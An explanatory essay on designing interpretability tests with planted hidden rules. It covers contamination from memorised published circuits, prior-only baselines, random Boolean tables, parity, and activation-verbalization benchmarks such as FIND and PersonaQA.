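# Randomly generated hidden rules in tests of interpretability

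## How an interpretability test can be passed by guessing

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks have learned and why they behave as they do. Engineers choose how a network trains but not what it learns, which ends up spread over millions or billions of numerical weights that nobody can simply read. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field mainly as a safety project, a way to find and correct faults that a model's outputs may not reveal. If a network has picked up something about the world that people don't know, they might also learn it from a good enough view of the network's insides.

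Microscope AI is the proposal to train a capable model and learn from what it knows by inspecting it, instead of letting it act. Evan Hubinger (evhub) described the idea in November 2019 in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, when Olah led an interpretability team at OpenAI. The post's example is Google Translate. An ordinary user gets translations from it, while a microscope would give access to the linguistic knowledge behind them. Olah doubted that microscopes could compete with systems that act for themselves, but he had not given up on them.

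When someone inspects a network and reports that it has learned a certain principle, it can be hard to check whether they are right. In a later review under evhub's post, Daniel Filan wrote that players had learned a good deal from the moves and win estimates of superhuman Go programs, but that as far as he knew, nobody had got any new Go knowledge from the programs' internals. Most of Go has no established theory to check such findings against, but Filan pointed out that mathematicians have a satisfactory theory of the late endgame, which a researcher could look for inside a program.

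Some researchers therefore use planted rules, so that they know the correct answer. The test's designer puts a planted rule into a model or simulated world and hides it from the analyst, the person or AI system that tries to recover it. Olah's team at OpenAI played an early version called the auditing game. One researcher altered an image classifier, for instance so that it labelled any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher then had to work out the alteration using only interpretability tools, without looking at the classifier's mistakes.

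Planting a rule makes a test less realistic. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which evaluates interpretability tools, cautions that results on implanted behaviours can vary with how the designer trained the model, and that nobody yet knows if they carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. *Pando* (2026), a benchmark of planted rules, accepts this loss of realism on the grounds that a method that struggles in such a favourable setting is unlikely to manage the harder real one. That is a fair argument about failures, but it doesn't help with successes, because an analyst may succeed without understanding the model's internals, by guessing a rule that is familiar or predictable.

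### Published circuits that a language model already knew

The best evidence that this happens comes from a test that used published findings in place of planted rules. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent to analyse circuits, which means working out what each component of a circuit contributes. A circuit is the subset of a network's components that together carry out one task. Many of these components are attention heads, which carry information from one position in a text to another. Researchers number heads by layer and then by position within the layer, so head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9. One much-studied circuit in the small language model GPT-2 Small handles indirect objects, such as producing "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

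The agent ran on Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.1 and worked on six circuit tasks from the literature. For each task it received twenty example prompts and a list of the circuit's components, which it studied one at a time. In every round it read the latest results, wrote down a few hypotheses and requested new experiments. It could check which words a head attended to, or which words a component's output favoured. It could also replace a component's activity with activity from a different sentence and see how the answer changed. It made an average of 14.2 tool calls per component. Another language model, GPT-5, then decided which of the human experts' descriptions each explanation matched.

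The agent did well by that measure, though not perfectly. So did a simpler system that received one fixed batch of experimental results and could not request more.

Then Haklay and colleagues asked Claude to describe the indirect-object circuit from memory, with no experiments and no web access. It answered that heads 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0 copy the right name to the end of the sentence, that four heads in layers 7 and 8 suppress attention to the repeated name, and went on to describe the remaining groups. GPT-5, the judge, could also describe much of the circuit from memory. The two descriptions agree about heads 9.6 and 9.9 but differ on heads 0.1 and 0.10, which Claude said detect the repeated name and GPT-5 said pass along information about neighbouring words. At least one description is therefore partly wrong, but an analyst can score on the test even with imperfect recall.

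Claude did not mention during the analysis that it recognised the task, and most of the explanations avoided the original paper's vocabulary. In one that did use it, the simpler system called head 9.9 a "name mover", the paper's own term. Haklay and colleagues were most surprised that neither system reproduced the published findings perfectly, although the model behind both had effectively been exposed to the answers.

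A second task shows guessing without any recall that the researchers could detect. The entity-tracking circuit deals with texts that put a series of objects into lettered boxes and end with something like "Box Z contains the". Claude was asked about this circuit several times and always said it did not recognise it. It then often explained that such a circuit would have to tie each object to its box, store the pairing, notice which box the last sentence asks about, and fetch the object. This was broadly what the human researchers had reported, but it was easy to guess because it is close to a restatement of the task. Claude was less accurate on details. In one reply it suggested that the fetching would happen in layers 8 to 11, whereas the published circuit has fetching heads as deep as layer 29, though the question had not named the model. The judge in the main test compared descriptions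 of what components do, which a sensible guess can largely get right.

How much of the agent's score came from memory? To find out, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the evidence. They shuffled the numbers in each experimental result on the indirect-object task and blended the shuffled version with the true one:

(1 − α) × original result + α × shuffled result

At α = 0 the agent sees the real results, and at α = 1 it sees pure noise. An agent working entirely from memory should do about equally well in both cases. Both systems got clearly worse once α rose above 0.7, so memory cannot be the whole explanation. Below that level they lost very little. Haklay and colleagues suggest that the systems were either filling in from memory or still finding the pattern under the noise.

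The second reading is more plausible than it may sound. Take a head that puts 0.87 of its attention on the correct name, as head 9.9 did in one of the prompts. At α = 0.7, the blended result has about 0.26 on that name and a false peak of about 0.61 elsewhere. An analyst looking at a single sentence would see the false peak as the main one. But if the shuffling differs from sentence to sentence, the false peak moves while the smaller true one stays on the correct name, and an analyst comparing ten sentences could notice. So the experiment rules out pure recitation but doesn't show how much memory contributed.

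Another weakness of published circuits as test material is that the answer key may be wrong. One of the six analyses, of the model Pythia-160M, labels head 2.6 a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the word just before. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of ordinary text, the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that was careful enough not to use the label would lose a mark.

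There are also few well-documented circuits, and other evaluations reuse them. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), which assesses AI agents that do interpretability research, takes its replication tasks from ten established results and gives the agent the hypothesis to test. This is a reasonable way to test whether an agent can carry out an analysis properly, but it can't show that the agent would have found the circuit. A planted rule makes the answer key reliable, because the designer knows what the rule is. Whether an agent could still guess the rule depends on how the designer chose it.

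### What a blind guess is worth

The analyst's prior is the set of probabilities that the analyst gives to the possible rules before seeing any evidence from the system. Write p(r) for the probability of rule r, and suppose for now that these probabilities are accurate, so that rules to which the analyst gives 30% turn out to be the planted one 30% of the time. An analyst with nothing else to go on does best by naming the most probable rule. The chance of being right is the best blind guess:

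max over r of p(r)

If the rule an analyst considers most probable has a 30% chance of being the planted one, the analyst can name it without examining the model and be right in about 30% of such tests. If the designer instead draws the rule uniformly at random from a list of 1,024, the chance of guessing it falls to 1/1,024, or about 0.1%, even for an analyst who has the whole list.

The same comparison can be made in bits. A probability p corresponds to −log₂ p bits, which is the number of times 1 must be halved to reach p, so 30 per cent is about 1.7 bits and 1/1,024 is exactly 10. When the planted rule is the first analyst's favourite, that analyst can become certain of it with less evidence than two clean yes-or-no answers provide, while the second analyst always needs the equivalent of ten. A correct answer in the second test is therefore much better evidence that the analyst learned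 something from the model.

Many tests never ask for the rule by name. They ask the analyst to predict what the system will output for new inputs, and this calls for a different calculation. For an input x, add up the probabilities of all the rules that would give output y, and call the total P(y | x). The analyst's best bet is the output with the largest total. Averaging over inputs gives the best blind prediction accuracy:

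average over x of (max over y of P(y | x))

Blind prediction accuracy is never lower than the chance of guessing the rule blind, because an analyst can always predict from the single most probable rule, and it can be far higher. Suppose a system has 100 possible inputs and answers yes or no to each. The designer always makes it answer no on 90 of them and tosses a fair coin for each of the other ten. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible rules, all equally likely, so a blind guess at the rule is right about once in a thousand tries. Yet an analyst who knows the set-up can predict, on average, 95% of the outputs correctly without touching the system, getting all 90 fixed answers right and five of the other ten. If the system had only the ten coin-toss inputs, there would still be 1,024 possible rules, but blind prediction accuracy would be 50%.

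If the candidate rules agree on most inputs, most of the hidden rule's outputs can be predicted even when it is impossible to tell which candidate is the hidden rule. Counting the candidates does not show how often they agree.

### Reporting the gain

A raw score reflects both what the analyst learned from the system and what the analyst assumed beforehand. Reporting the gain over the prior-only baseline corrects for this. That baseline is the score an analyst gets with the task description but no evidence from the system. In the example with 100 inputs, the baseline is 95%, so a score of 97% is a gain of two points out of a possible five. In the ten-input version, the baseline is 50%, so a score of 97% averaged over many rules would be a gain of 47 points out of a possible 50.

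The baseline has to come from the same analyst who takes the test. A newer language model may have been trained on more papers than an older one, so it could score higher with the same interpretability tool without using the tool any better. Adding more test questions won't fix this, because it makes the average more precise without removing the effect of guessing.

*ReplicationBench* (2025) tests whether AI agents can reproduce results from astrophysics papers. It estimated that models could produce the papers' answers from memory less than 9% of the time, but warned that the real extent of contamination might be greater. It also found that a task description can give the answer away. Some agents scored more than 15% higher by copying key values that the testers had left visible in the manuscripts.

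Haklay and colleagues' noise test comes close to a prior-only baseline at α = 1, where the experimental results carry almost no information, although shuffled results may mislead an analyst in a way that missing ones would not. In their entity-tracking case, Claude denied knowing the circuit and then described it fairly well. A tester who asked only "do you recognise this?" would have set the baseline too low, so it is better to ask for the analyst's best answer.

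The prior-only baseline doesn't correct for the possibility that an analyst may work out a rule by watching what the system does, without looking inside it. *Pando* therefore gives every analyst the same ten examples of the model's answers, but gives only some analysts the output of an interpretability tool. Subtracting the prior-only baseline shows how much an analyst learned from the system by any route, and comparing the two groups shows how much of that needed the tool.

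### Priors that don't help and priors that mislead

Designers have two ways to stop an analyst's background knowledge from helping, and they have different effects. For example, a sealed device might have a plus sign on its lid, take two numbers and return one. The test allows four rules: sum, difference, product, or the larger of the two numbers. Because of the plus sign, an analyst assigns a 90% probability to the sum and splits the remaining 10% evenly among the other rules.

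If the designer ignores the lid and picks one of the four rules at random, an analyst who answers "sum" is right 25% of the time, which is no better than chance. This is an uninformative prior, because the designer chose the rule independently of what the analyst knows. The 90% figure rested on a mistake about how the device was made. If the designer deliberately avoids the sum, the same answer is never right. This is a misleading prior, which makes guesses worse than chance because the designer chose the rule to contradict what the analyst knows.

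The misleading version is stricter in one way, because an analyst who ignores the evidence and gives the familiar answer will always fail. But it also requires more evidence. Our analyst gave the true rule a probability of only 3.3%, so needs about 4.9 bits of evidence to become certain of it, while someone who started with four equally likely rules needs 2. A low score could mean that the tool revealed little, or that the analyst saw the evidence and trusted the plus sign anyway. The second explanation is less of a concern with an uninformative prior, provided the analyst understands that the rule was drawn at random.

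Misleading priors also stop misleading an analyst who learns the designer's policy. An analyst who knows that the device never computes the sum can guess among the three remaining options and be right 33% of the time, compared with 25% when the rule is drawn at random.

The same holds for any generator, meaning the program that draws planted rules and the probability it gives to each. An analyst who knows the generator can use its probabilities as a prior, so the two blind scores should be calculated from them. No analyst can then beat those scores on average without evidence from the system. This is an advantage over a rule that a person invented, for which nobody can write down the probabilities and the tester has to measure what particular analysts guess. The blind scores are low only if the generator spreads its probability widely and its rules give different outputs on most inputs. Even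 an analyst who has never seen the program may learn from a few solved examples which rules it tends to draw.

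## Random lookup tables and Boolean functions

A designer can guarantee an uninformative prior by writing out every possible input and tossing a fair coin for each output.

This is usually done with a Boolean function, a rule that takes n inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns 0 or 1. Its table has one row for each combination of inputs, or 2ⁿ rows. Each row can hold either output, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible functions. Two inputs allow 16 of them, including "and" and "or". Three inputs allow 256, and ten allow 2^1,024, a number with 309 digits.

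### Guessing the rest of a table

A truth table with four inputs has 16 rows, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible functions. Suppose the designer picks one uniformly at random, trains a network on all 16 rows, and shows the analyst ten of them. Then 2⁶ = 64 functions match those ten rows, one for each way of filling in the other six.

For each of the six unseen rows, such as 1011, 32 of the 64 remaining functions give 0 and 32 give 1, so either answer has a 50% chance of being right. Every strategy therefore averages three correct answers out of six and has a 1/64 chance of getting all six right.

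This holds even when the visible rows seem to show a pattern. If all ten outputs happened to equal the first input, the function that copies its first input would be no more probable than any of the other 63, though most people would conclude that it was the right one. The same limit applies to machine learners. As Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, the "no free lunch" theorems imply that learning methods do equally badly when averaged over all possible target functions.

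To score above 50%, the analyst needs more information from the network. If the tester gives the analyst the weights, the analyst can run the network on the six missing rows and copy the answers, so even a perfect score would not be evidence of interpretability. The tester has to give the analyst something less, such as readings of the network's internal activity on the ten visible rows.

In practice, an arbitrary table small enough to plant in a network is also small enough to recover by running the network on every input. Nobody could run a network on all 2⁵⁰ rows of a 50-input table, but the network would need at least 2⁵⁰ bits of weights, about 140 terabytes, to store an arbitrary one. A designer can fill in only a few rows of a huge table, as PersonaQA does with random facts about invented people, but then the analyst needs to know which inputs have entries.

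### Why there is no short explanation

The drawback of blocking guesses this thoroughly is that a correct explanation of the rule is about as long as the table, as a counting argument shows. A table on ten inputs has 1,024 rows, so writing down its outputs takes 1,024 bits. If people agree on a language that describes tables with strings of bits, each string can describe at most one table. Fewer than 2^1,015 strings have 1,014 bits or less, and there are 2^1,024 tables, so fewer than one table in 512 has a description that saves ten bits or more, and fewer than one in 2^99 has a description that saves 100 or more.

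People need to agree on the language before they see the table, because otherwise someone could define the letter A to mean that table and claim to have described it in one letter. The length of the shortest description in a fixed programming language is called Kolmogorov complexity. No program can compute it for every table, so researchers use substitutes such as measures based on file compression.

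Most tables still need a description of more than 500 bits even if the explanation only has to be right about at least 90% of the rows. Any single set of predictions is that accurate for at most about 2⁴⁷⁹ tables, so it would take at least 2⁵⁴⁵ different sets to cover every table.

Structured knowledge can be described much more briefly than by listing every case, because its parts are reused or follow a common principle. A typical random table has no such structure. Recovering one shows that a tool can read stored information out of a network, which is worth knowing, but doesn't test whether the tool can find a principle. Microscope AI would need to find principles much more than it would need to read out stored information.

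### How networks store arbitrary associations

One can easily build a network for any table by hand. The network has one hidden unit (a unit between the inputs and the output) for each row whose output is 1, and that unit switches on for that row alone. For the row 0110, the unit adds the second and third inputs, subtracts the first and fourth, subtracts 1, and replaces any negative result with zero. This gives 1 on 0110 and 0 on every other row. The network's output is the sum of these units. If more than half the rows have output 1, building units for the 0 rows and subtracting their sum from 1 takes fewer units. A table with ten inputs has 1,024 rows, so it never requires more than 512 hidden units.

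A general result of this kind comes from Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*. They showed that a network with l hidden layers can express every Boolean function of n inputs if each layer has this many units:

n + 2^(n − 1 − log₂ l) + 1

For ten inputs, that is 523 units in a single layer, or 139 in each of four layers. The exponential term doubles with each added input.

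*Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) gives a similar construction for facts, treating each as a subject, a relation and an answer. Its network assigns three hidden units to every possible pairing of a subject with an answer, and it can recover any part of a stored fact from the other two. With 1,000 subjects and 20 possible answers, this would take 60,000 units. Both constructions are fully readable because each unit has one function, but reading them reveals only the list of cases.

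Training does not require networks to be so tidy. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to work out how the language model Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport each of 1,500 real athletes plays. They isolated five layers, with about 50,000 neurons, that reliably looked up the sport from an athlete's name, but they could not fully explain how those layers did it.

In the fourth post of the series, the Google DeepMind team argues that this failure should not be surprising. A hypothetical neuron might output 3 for LeBron James, 1 for Aaron Judge, and so on through all the athletes. That list would describe exactly what the neuron does. For a neuron in an image classifier, a similar list might have a shorter and more useful description, such as "responds to a vertical edge on the left", because many images share edges and edges help to classify them. In a task of pure memorisation,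 no shared property helps to predict the answer, so a shorter description would have nothing to refer to. The team concludes that the only complete explanation of such a network is the lookup table itself.

The argument convincingly rules out meaningful intermediate steps for random tables, but the team acknowledges that the lookup could still be organised in some other way, for instance if each neuron contributed weakly and independently to an answer. The argument also doesn't imply that the stored answers are unreadable, since the team had already found which layers did the lookup. The athletes are an imperfect example of a random table, because a surname alone gives some clue to the sport. The team calls such cases "memorisation with rules of thumb" and expects to find meaningful structure for the part that a rule of thumb covers.

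Even when a rule has parts, the signs of them in a network's weights can fade as the number of parts grows. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) studies networks trained on Boolean formulas built from clauses, which are short conditions on a few inputs. It proposes that the networks represent these conditions with a particular code in their weights. If so, hidden neurons that push the output up should have a negative bias, a built-in offset that keeps them off until enough of their inputs are on. With few clauses, all or nearly all of these neurons had one. The pattern weakened at around 15 to 20 clauses, whatever the size of the hidden layer. In the two larger sizes, it weakened while the networks were still computing the formula accurately.

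### Networks favour simple functions

Networks can represent any table, but giving a network random weights produces a very different set of rules from filling in a table by coin toss. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) took a network with seven inputs and two hidden layers of 40 units, which can express almost all of the 2¹²⁸ possible functions. They drew its weights at random up to ten billion times and counted how often each function appeared.

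If all functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹ and the researchers would almost certainly never have seen the same one twice. Instead, a few simple functions came up again and again. The probability of the function ranked r in order of frequency closely followed

P(r) = 1 / (r × ln 2¹²⁸)

By this formula, the most common function has a probability of about 1.1%, and the thousand most common together account for about 8% of draws. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. That estimate extends the formula far beyond what ten billion samples can reveal, but they directly counted the common functions, which are the ones that matter to a guesser.

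Mingard and colleagues proved part of this in 2019 for the simplest kind of network, the perceptron, which adds up its weighted inputs and outputs 1 if the total is positive. When its weights are random and symmetric around zero, and it has no offset, the number of rows on which it outputs 1 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1. In one draw out of 128, a perceptron with seven inputs therefore outputs 0 on every row. If coin tosses filled in the table, the chance of getting all 0s would be one in 2¹²⁸. Mingard and colleagues also showed that adding layers strengthens the bias toward lopsided tables.

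Random weights are only the starting point for training, so Mingard and colleagues (2025) also studied networks trained on part of a table. These networks again had seven inputs, but now had ten layers of 40 units. The researchers trained them on 64 of the 128 rows until they made no mistakes on those rows, then tested them on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random starting points for each target function. The targets ranged from very regular to very irregular, as measured by a compression-based complexity score.

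Drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution weakened the networks' preference for simple functions. Networks with a stronger preference did much better on simple targets, but this advantage shrank as the targets became more complex. On very complex targets, both kinds did badly. For comparison, a learner that picked at random among the 2⁶⁴ functions matching the training rows did no better than chance on any target.

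The strength of the bias matters because each extra bit of complexity roughly doubles the number of available functions. In the strongly biased networks, the probability of an individual function roughly halved with each extra bit, so the two effects cancelled and simple functions remained reasonably likely. In the weakly biased networks, the simplest functions were still around 10²⁵ times more probable than the average function, but this was not enough to offset the much larger number of complicated ones.

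A designer who plants a random table should train the network on every row. A network trained on only half of a 128-row random table would get about 32 of the other 64 rows wrong. The designer's answer key would then misdescribe the network, and an analyst who read the network perfectly would score about 75% against that key. An analyst might also be able to guess the network's answers on the untrained rows by training another network on the same half, because both would share a bias toward simple functions.

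The bias is also a reason to doubt that random tables resemble what capable models learn. Mingard and colleagues argue that neural networks succeed in science because their preference for simplicity matches structure in the natural world. If so, much of what people want to read out of a capable model comes from structured data, which random tables leave out. However, language models also memorise many arbitrary facts, and random tables imitate those fairly well.

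### Rules that read three inputs out of ten

A compromise is to make the rule depend on only a few inputs. Suppose the designer picks three of ten inputs at random, then tosses coins to fill in a table for those three. There are 120 ways to choose the inputs and 256 tables for each choice, which gives at most 30,720 rules. Specifying one takes just under 15 bits, compared with 1,024 for an arbitrary table on all ten inputs. *Pando* makes a similar compromise by using small decision trees as its rules.

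The count is "at most" 30,720 because some of these rules are the same. Each of the 120 choices of three inputs has one all-zero table, and all of these tables produce the rule "always answer 0". A generator that doesn't remove duplicates therefore draws that rule with probability 120/30,720, or 1 in 256, so an analyst who guesses it without evidence will be right far more often than the total suggests. The designer can fix this by discarding any table whose output doesn't depend on all three inputs, which leaves 218 tables for each choice, or 26,160 equally likely rules.

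Before seeing any examples, an analyst still can't predict outputs correctly more than 50% of the time. Each example gives at most one bit, so it takes at least 15 examples to single out a rule reliably. An analyst who tests all 120 choices of inputs against about 50 random rows will usually find the right one without looking inside the network. If the table is arbitrary, those 50 rows don't help predict the other 974.

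*Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (2026) turns this weakness into a learning method. The method estimates each input's influence, which is how often changing that input alone changes the output, and learns smaller tables on the inputs that seem to matter. This improved accuracy when data were scarce and the target suited the method. But estimating influence requires pairs of rows that differ in a single input. Fifty random rows from a ten-input table contain only about 12 such pairs, little more than one per input, so the exhaustive search over 120 choices would work better here.

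A rule that depends on only three of ten inputs can be stated in a sentence: look at inputs 2, 5 and 9, then consult these eight entries. Each entry covers 128 rows of the full table. The tester can also give partial credit. A random guess has a 1 in 120 chance of naming the right three inputs, but an analyst who finds only two of them, and learns the more common output for each combination of those two, will still predict roughly three-quarters of the rows correctly on average. The eight entries are arbitrary, so the only general principle to discover is that seven inputs don't matter.

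Rules that read only a few of their inputs also avoid the storage problem that limits arbitrary tables. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on such rules. In one family, each rule used four of 40 inputs. A full table for 40 inputs has more than a trillion rows, so the network could not have seen most of them. Even when 10% of the training labels were wrong, the transformers generalised almost perfectly on these rules. LSTMs, an older type of network that reads its input one step at a time, fitted the wrong labels and generalised poorly.

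The same researchers trained both types on 1,000 strings of 40 bits with random labels. Both learned all the labels, but the transformers' functions had much lower sensitivity, which is the share of single-input changes that alter a function's output. Sensitivity is about 1/2 for a random table and at most 3/10 for a rule that reads three of ten inputs. A transformer can evidently memorise random labels and still have fairly low sensitivity on strings it has not seen.

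### Parity, a short rule that is hard to learn

Limiting the number of inputs makes a rule both shorter and easier to learn, but a short rule can still be hard to learn. One example is parity, which outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The input 1011 has three ones, so its parity is 1. Changing any single input changes the answer, which gives parity a sensitivity of 1, the highest possible. Yet computing the parity of ten inputs takes only nine "exclusive or" operations, each of which checks whether two bits differ.

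A designer can turn this into a family of planted rules by choosing at random which of the ten inputs to include. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 choices, so each rule takes ten bits to specify. Any two of these rules agree on exactly half the rows. Even an analyst who identified every relevant input except one would therefore score only about 50% on held-out accuracy, the share of rows not shown to the analyst on which the recovered rule gives the right output.

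An analyst who knows that the rule is a parity and can choose the examples needs only ten, because setting one input to 1 and the rest to 0 shows whether the rule includes that input. If the examples are random, about a dozen are enough on average. Parity therefore protects a test well only against people who don't suspect it.

The half-and-half agreement also explains why training struggles. Gradient descent, the usual training method, improves a network in small steps, each of which has to reduce its errors slightly. A network that has found all but one of the relevant inputs is no more accurate than one that has found none, so gradient descent has little to guide its next step. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) states that gradient descent cannot learn the class of parities in a number of steps polynomial in the number of inputs. For one type of network,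 arranged as a tree, the paper proves that no false minimum (of the kind with the smallest possible weights) blocks the way to parity. A downhill path exists even from a half-learned state, but it is hard to follow because it starts out extremely flat, and flatter still with more inputs.

Transformers have been a popular test case because their difficulty learning parity is easy to mistake for an inability to represent it. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) treats learning and representation as separate questions, and *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) notes that researchers have built transformers by hand that compute parity, even though training rarely finds them. Consistent with this, a theorem in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) shows that a transformer with uniformly random weights almost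 surely fails to recognise parity once the input is long enough. The theorem also applies to parity on a few fixed inputs and to copying a single input. But transformers in the paper's experiments reliably learned to copy the first input at moderate lengths, so the theorem is a poor guide to which small rules a designer can plant.

Training on intermediate steps makes parity much easier to learn. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) proves that transformers can learn the parity of k inputs when they write out a chain of partial results, because each step then involves the parity of only two bits. According to *Trapped by simplicity* (2026), transformers' preference for low-sensitivity functions makes them worse at recovering some Boolean functions from noisy inputs, including functions that a learner with a different bias could in principle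 find.

With only ten inputs, a designer could avoid most of these difficulties by training on all 1,024 rows until the network gets every one right. But the network might then have memorised the table, in which case "parity" would correctly describe its behaviour but not how it works. It might also have found a shortcut, such as counting the ones and looking up whether the count is odd, which needs only 11 stored answers, for the counts from 0 to 10. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* mentions earlier work in which a transformer's internal layer memorised which numbers are odd. Withholding a few hundred rows from training would help to detect memorisation of the table, since a network that had only memorised it would get many of those rows wrong. Telling the counting shortcut from a chain of "exclusive or" operations would still require looking inside the network, because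 both give the right answer on every row.

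## Facts with exceptions, shuffled facts and invented facts

A random lookup table is unrelated to anything an analyst already knows, but much of what a language model learns is about a world the analyst knows too. Designers who want a more realistic test can alter real facts. They might add one exception to a familiar rule, or change so much that nothing familiar remains.

### A familiar fact with one exception

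*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) is an early benchmark that includes facts with exceptions. It has 2,275 functions: 1,000 on numbers, 1,000 on strings of text, and 275 that imitate parts of a language model. In the last group, 75 functions are built on real facts and cover 25 relations, such as the capital of a country, the composer of an opera or the colour of a gemstone. Each relation has a plain version and two versions with an exception. For example, one function returns a country's capital, but returns "undefined" if the country is in South America.

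The language model Vicuna-13B produced the outputs of these 275 functions by following written instructions; they are not separately trained networks. The analysts, also language models, could only send inputs and read the outputs, so the benchmark doesn't test whether anyone can examine a model's internals. For the factual relations, it tests whether an analyst notices that a familiar rule no longer holds.

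Eight of the 25 relations take a country as input, so an analyst can't tell in advance which one a function computes. But a single example, such as Japan and Tokyo, is nearly enough to identify it, and the analyst can fill in the other capitals from general knowledge. An analyst who never suspects an exception would be right about roughly 183 of the world's 195 countries, or 94%. The exception makes general knowledge a misleading prior only for the 12 countries in South America, where it gives the wrong answer every time.

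The instructions warned the analysts that the expected rule might fail for some inputs and asked them to describe any such region. Each description was scored by how often another language model could use it to pick the function's real behaviour from three input-output pairs, in ten trials per function. Picking at random would score about 0.33. On the factual relations, GPT-4 scored 0.78 when it chose its own test inputs, 0.74 when it saw only a fixed set of examples, and 0.92 when it started from those examples and then ran its own tests. GPT-3.5 scored 0.37 when choosing its own inputs, and the larger of two Llama 2 models scored 0.47. These models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to how well current models would do.

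Schwettmann and colleagues report that GPT-4 missed the exception in almost all cases. It described the altered function in nearly the same way as the unaltered one. Its scores were still respectable and mostly didn't reflect this failure, because only two of the ten questions concerned the exception. "Maps countries to their capitals" is enough to answer the other eight, and a judge who picked at random on the last two would score about 87% on average. Functions with an exception even scored slightly higher than functions without one.

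Schwettmann and colleagues think the analysts probably tested too few inputs. That is plausible, since a random sample of ten countries would miss South America about half the time, and GPT-4 averaged only about four rounds of testing per function across the benchmark. The researchers suggest adding more questions about the exceptional region. Reporting held-out accuracy for that region separately would be better still, because a good score on the familiar part couldn't then make up for missing the only part the analyst had to discover.

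### Putting a model's internal state into words

When a language model reads a text, each of its layers produces lists of numbers called activations. In activation verbalization, a second language model, the verbalizer, receives some of the activations of the first model, the target, and answers a question about them in ordinary words. This gives an analyst more information than the target's inputs and outputs alone. The verbalizer often starts as a copy of the target.

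*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) examines two such methods. Patchscopes needs no training when the two models are the same. It takes the activation from a single position in the text, inserts it into each of the verbalizer's layers in turn, and collects one answer per layer. The usual scoring counts the result as correct if any of those answers contains the right one. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) first trains the verbalizer on questions and answers about activations. It uses the activations from every position in the text and gives one answer.

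The verbalizer's knowledge of the world weakens both methods. Suppose the target's input is "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin" and the tester asks the verbalizer for the country's official currency. A verbalizer that can decode "New Zealand" from the activations can answer from its own knowledge. Its correct answer would show only that the activations preserve the input text, which the tester already had.

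To find out how much this matters, Li and colleagues gave the text and the question, without any activations, to an ordinary copy of Llama 3.1 8B as a prior-only baseline. They used six kinds of fact from earlier studies of verbalization, including currencies, athletes' sports and the makers of products. The baseline averaged 0.64, the same as LIT, while Patchscopes averaged 0.38. With another model, Ministral 8B, the baseline scored 0.68, LIT 0.61 and Patchscopes 0.27. Although LIT and the baseline tied overall on Llama, LIT did better on athletes and worse on the origins of foods. The Patchscopes figure is also unreliable, since it rose to 0.49 when the researchers ran the same jobs in a different order.

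A separate model, trained to reconstruct the input text from the activations, recovered it almost word for word when given all the activations from one layer. An ordinary Llama answered from the reconstructed text and again averaged 0.64. A verbalizer could therefore match LIT's score by reconstructing the target's input, without using any knowledge stored in the target.

This doesn't prove that verbalizers work that way. Both models encode the fact that New Zealand uses dollars, so the benchmark can't show which of them supplied the answer. A test could show this only if the target encoded a fact that the verbalizer did not.

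### Three sets of biographies

Li and colleagues created such a test, PersonaQA, by making up 72 people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game. Language models wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, about 36,000 texts in all, and the researchers trained a target model on them. In the test, the target reads only "My name is" followed by the person's name. The verbalizer then has to complete a phrase such as "The country of origin for", and its answer counts as correct if the right word appears within the first 20 tokens (words or pieces of words).

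The biographies come in three versions. In the first, the attributes fit the person's name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan, eats biryani and plays cricket. PersonaQA-Shuffled keeps the same names and attributes but shuffles the attributes among the people, so Mohammad Aziz comes from France, eats Argentine barbecue and likes skiing. In PersonaQA-Fantasy, both the names and the attributes are invented. For example, Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays zephyrball.

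The researchers trained a separate target on each version. With Llama as both target and verbalizer, the scores averaged over the six attributes were:

| Biographies | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the name | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Attributes shuffled | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Names and attributes invented | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

LIT did much better than the text-only baseline on the first version, but this does not establish that it was reading the target's knowledge. The baseline tended to give long answers and lost marks when they ran past 20 tokens, whereas LIT had been trained to be brief. The comparison breaks the rule that a baseline should come from the same analyst who takes the test. In the extreme case of Ministral, the text-only baseline named the right country for 3% of people and LIT did so for all of them.

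Shuffling removes the clue in the name. The designer assigns countries without regard to names, so guessing from a stereotype is no more accurate than picking at random from the same list. LIT's accuracy on country fell from 0.72 to 0.03 with Llama and from 1.00 to 0.01 with Ministral.

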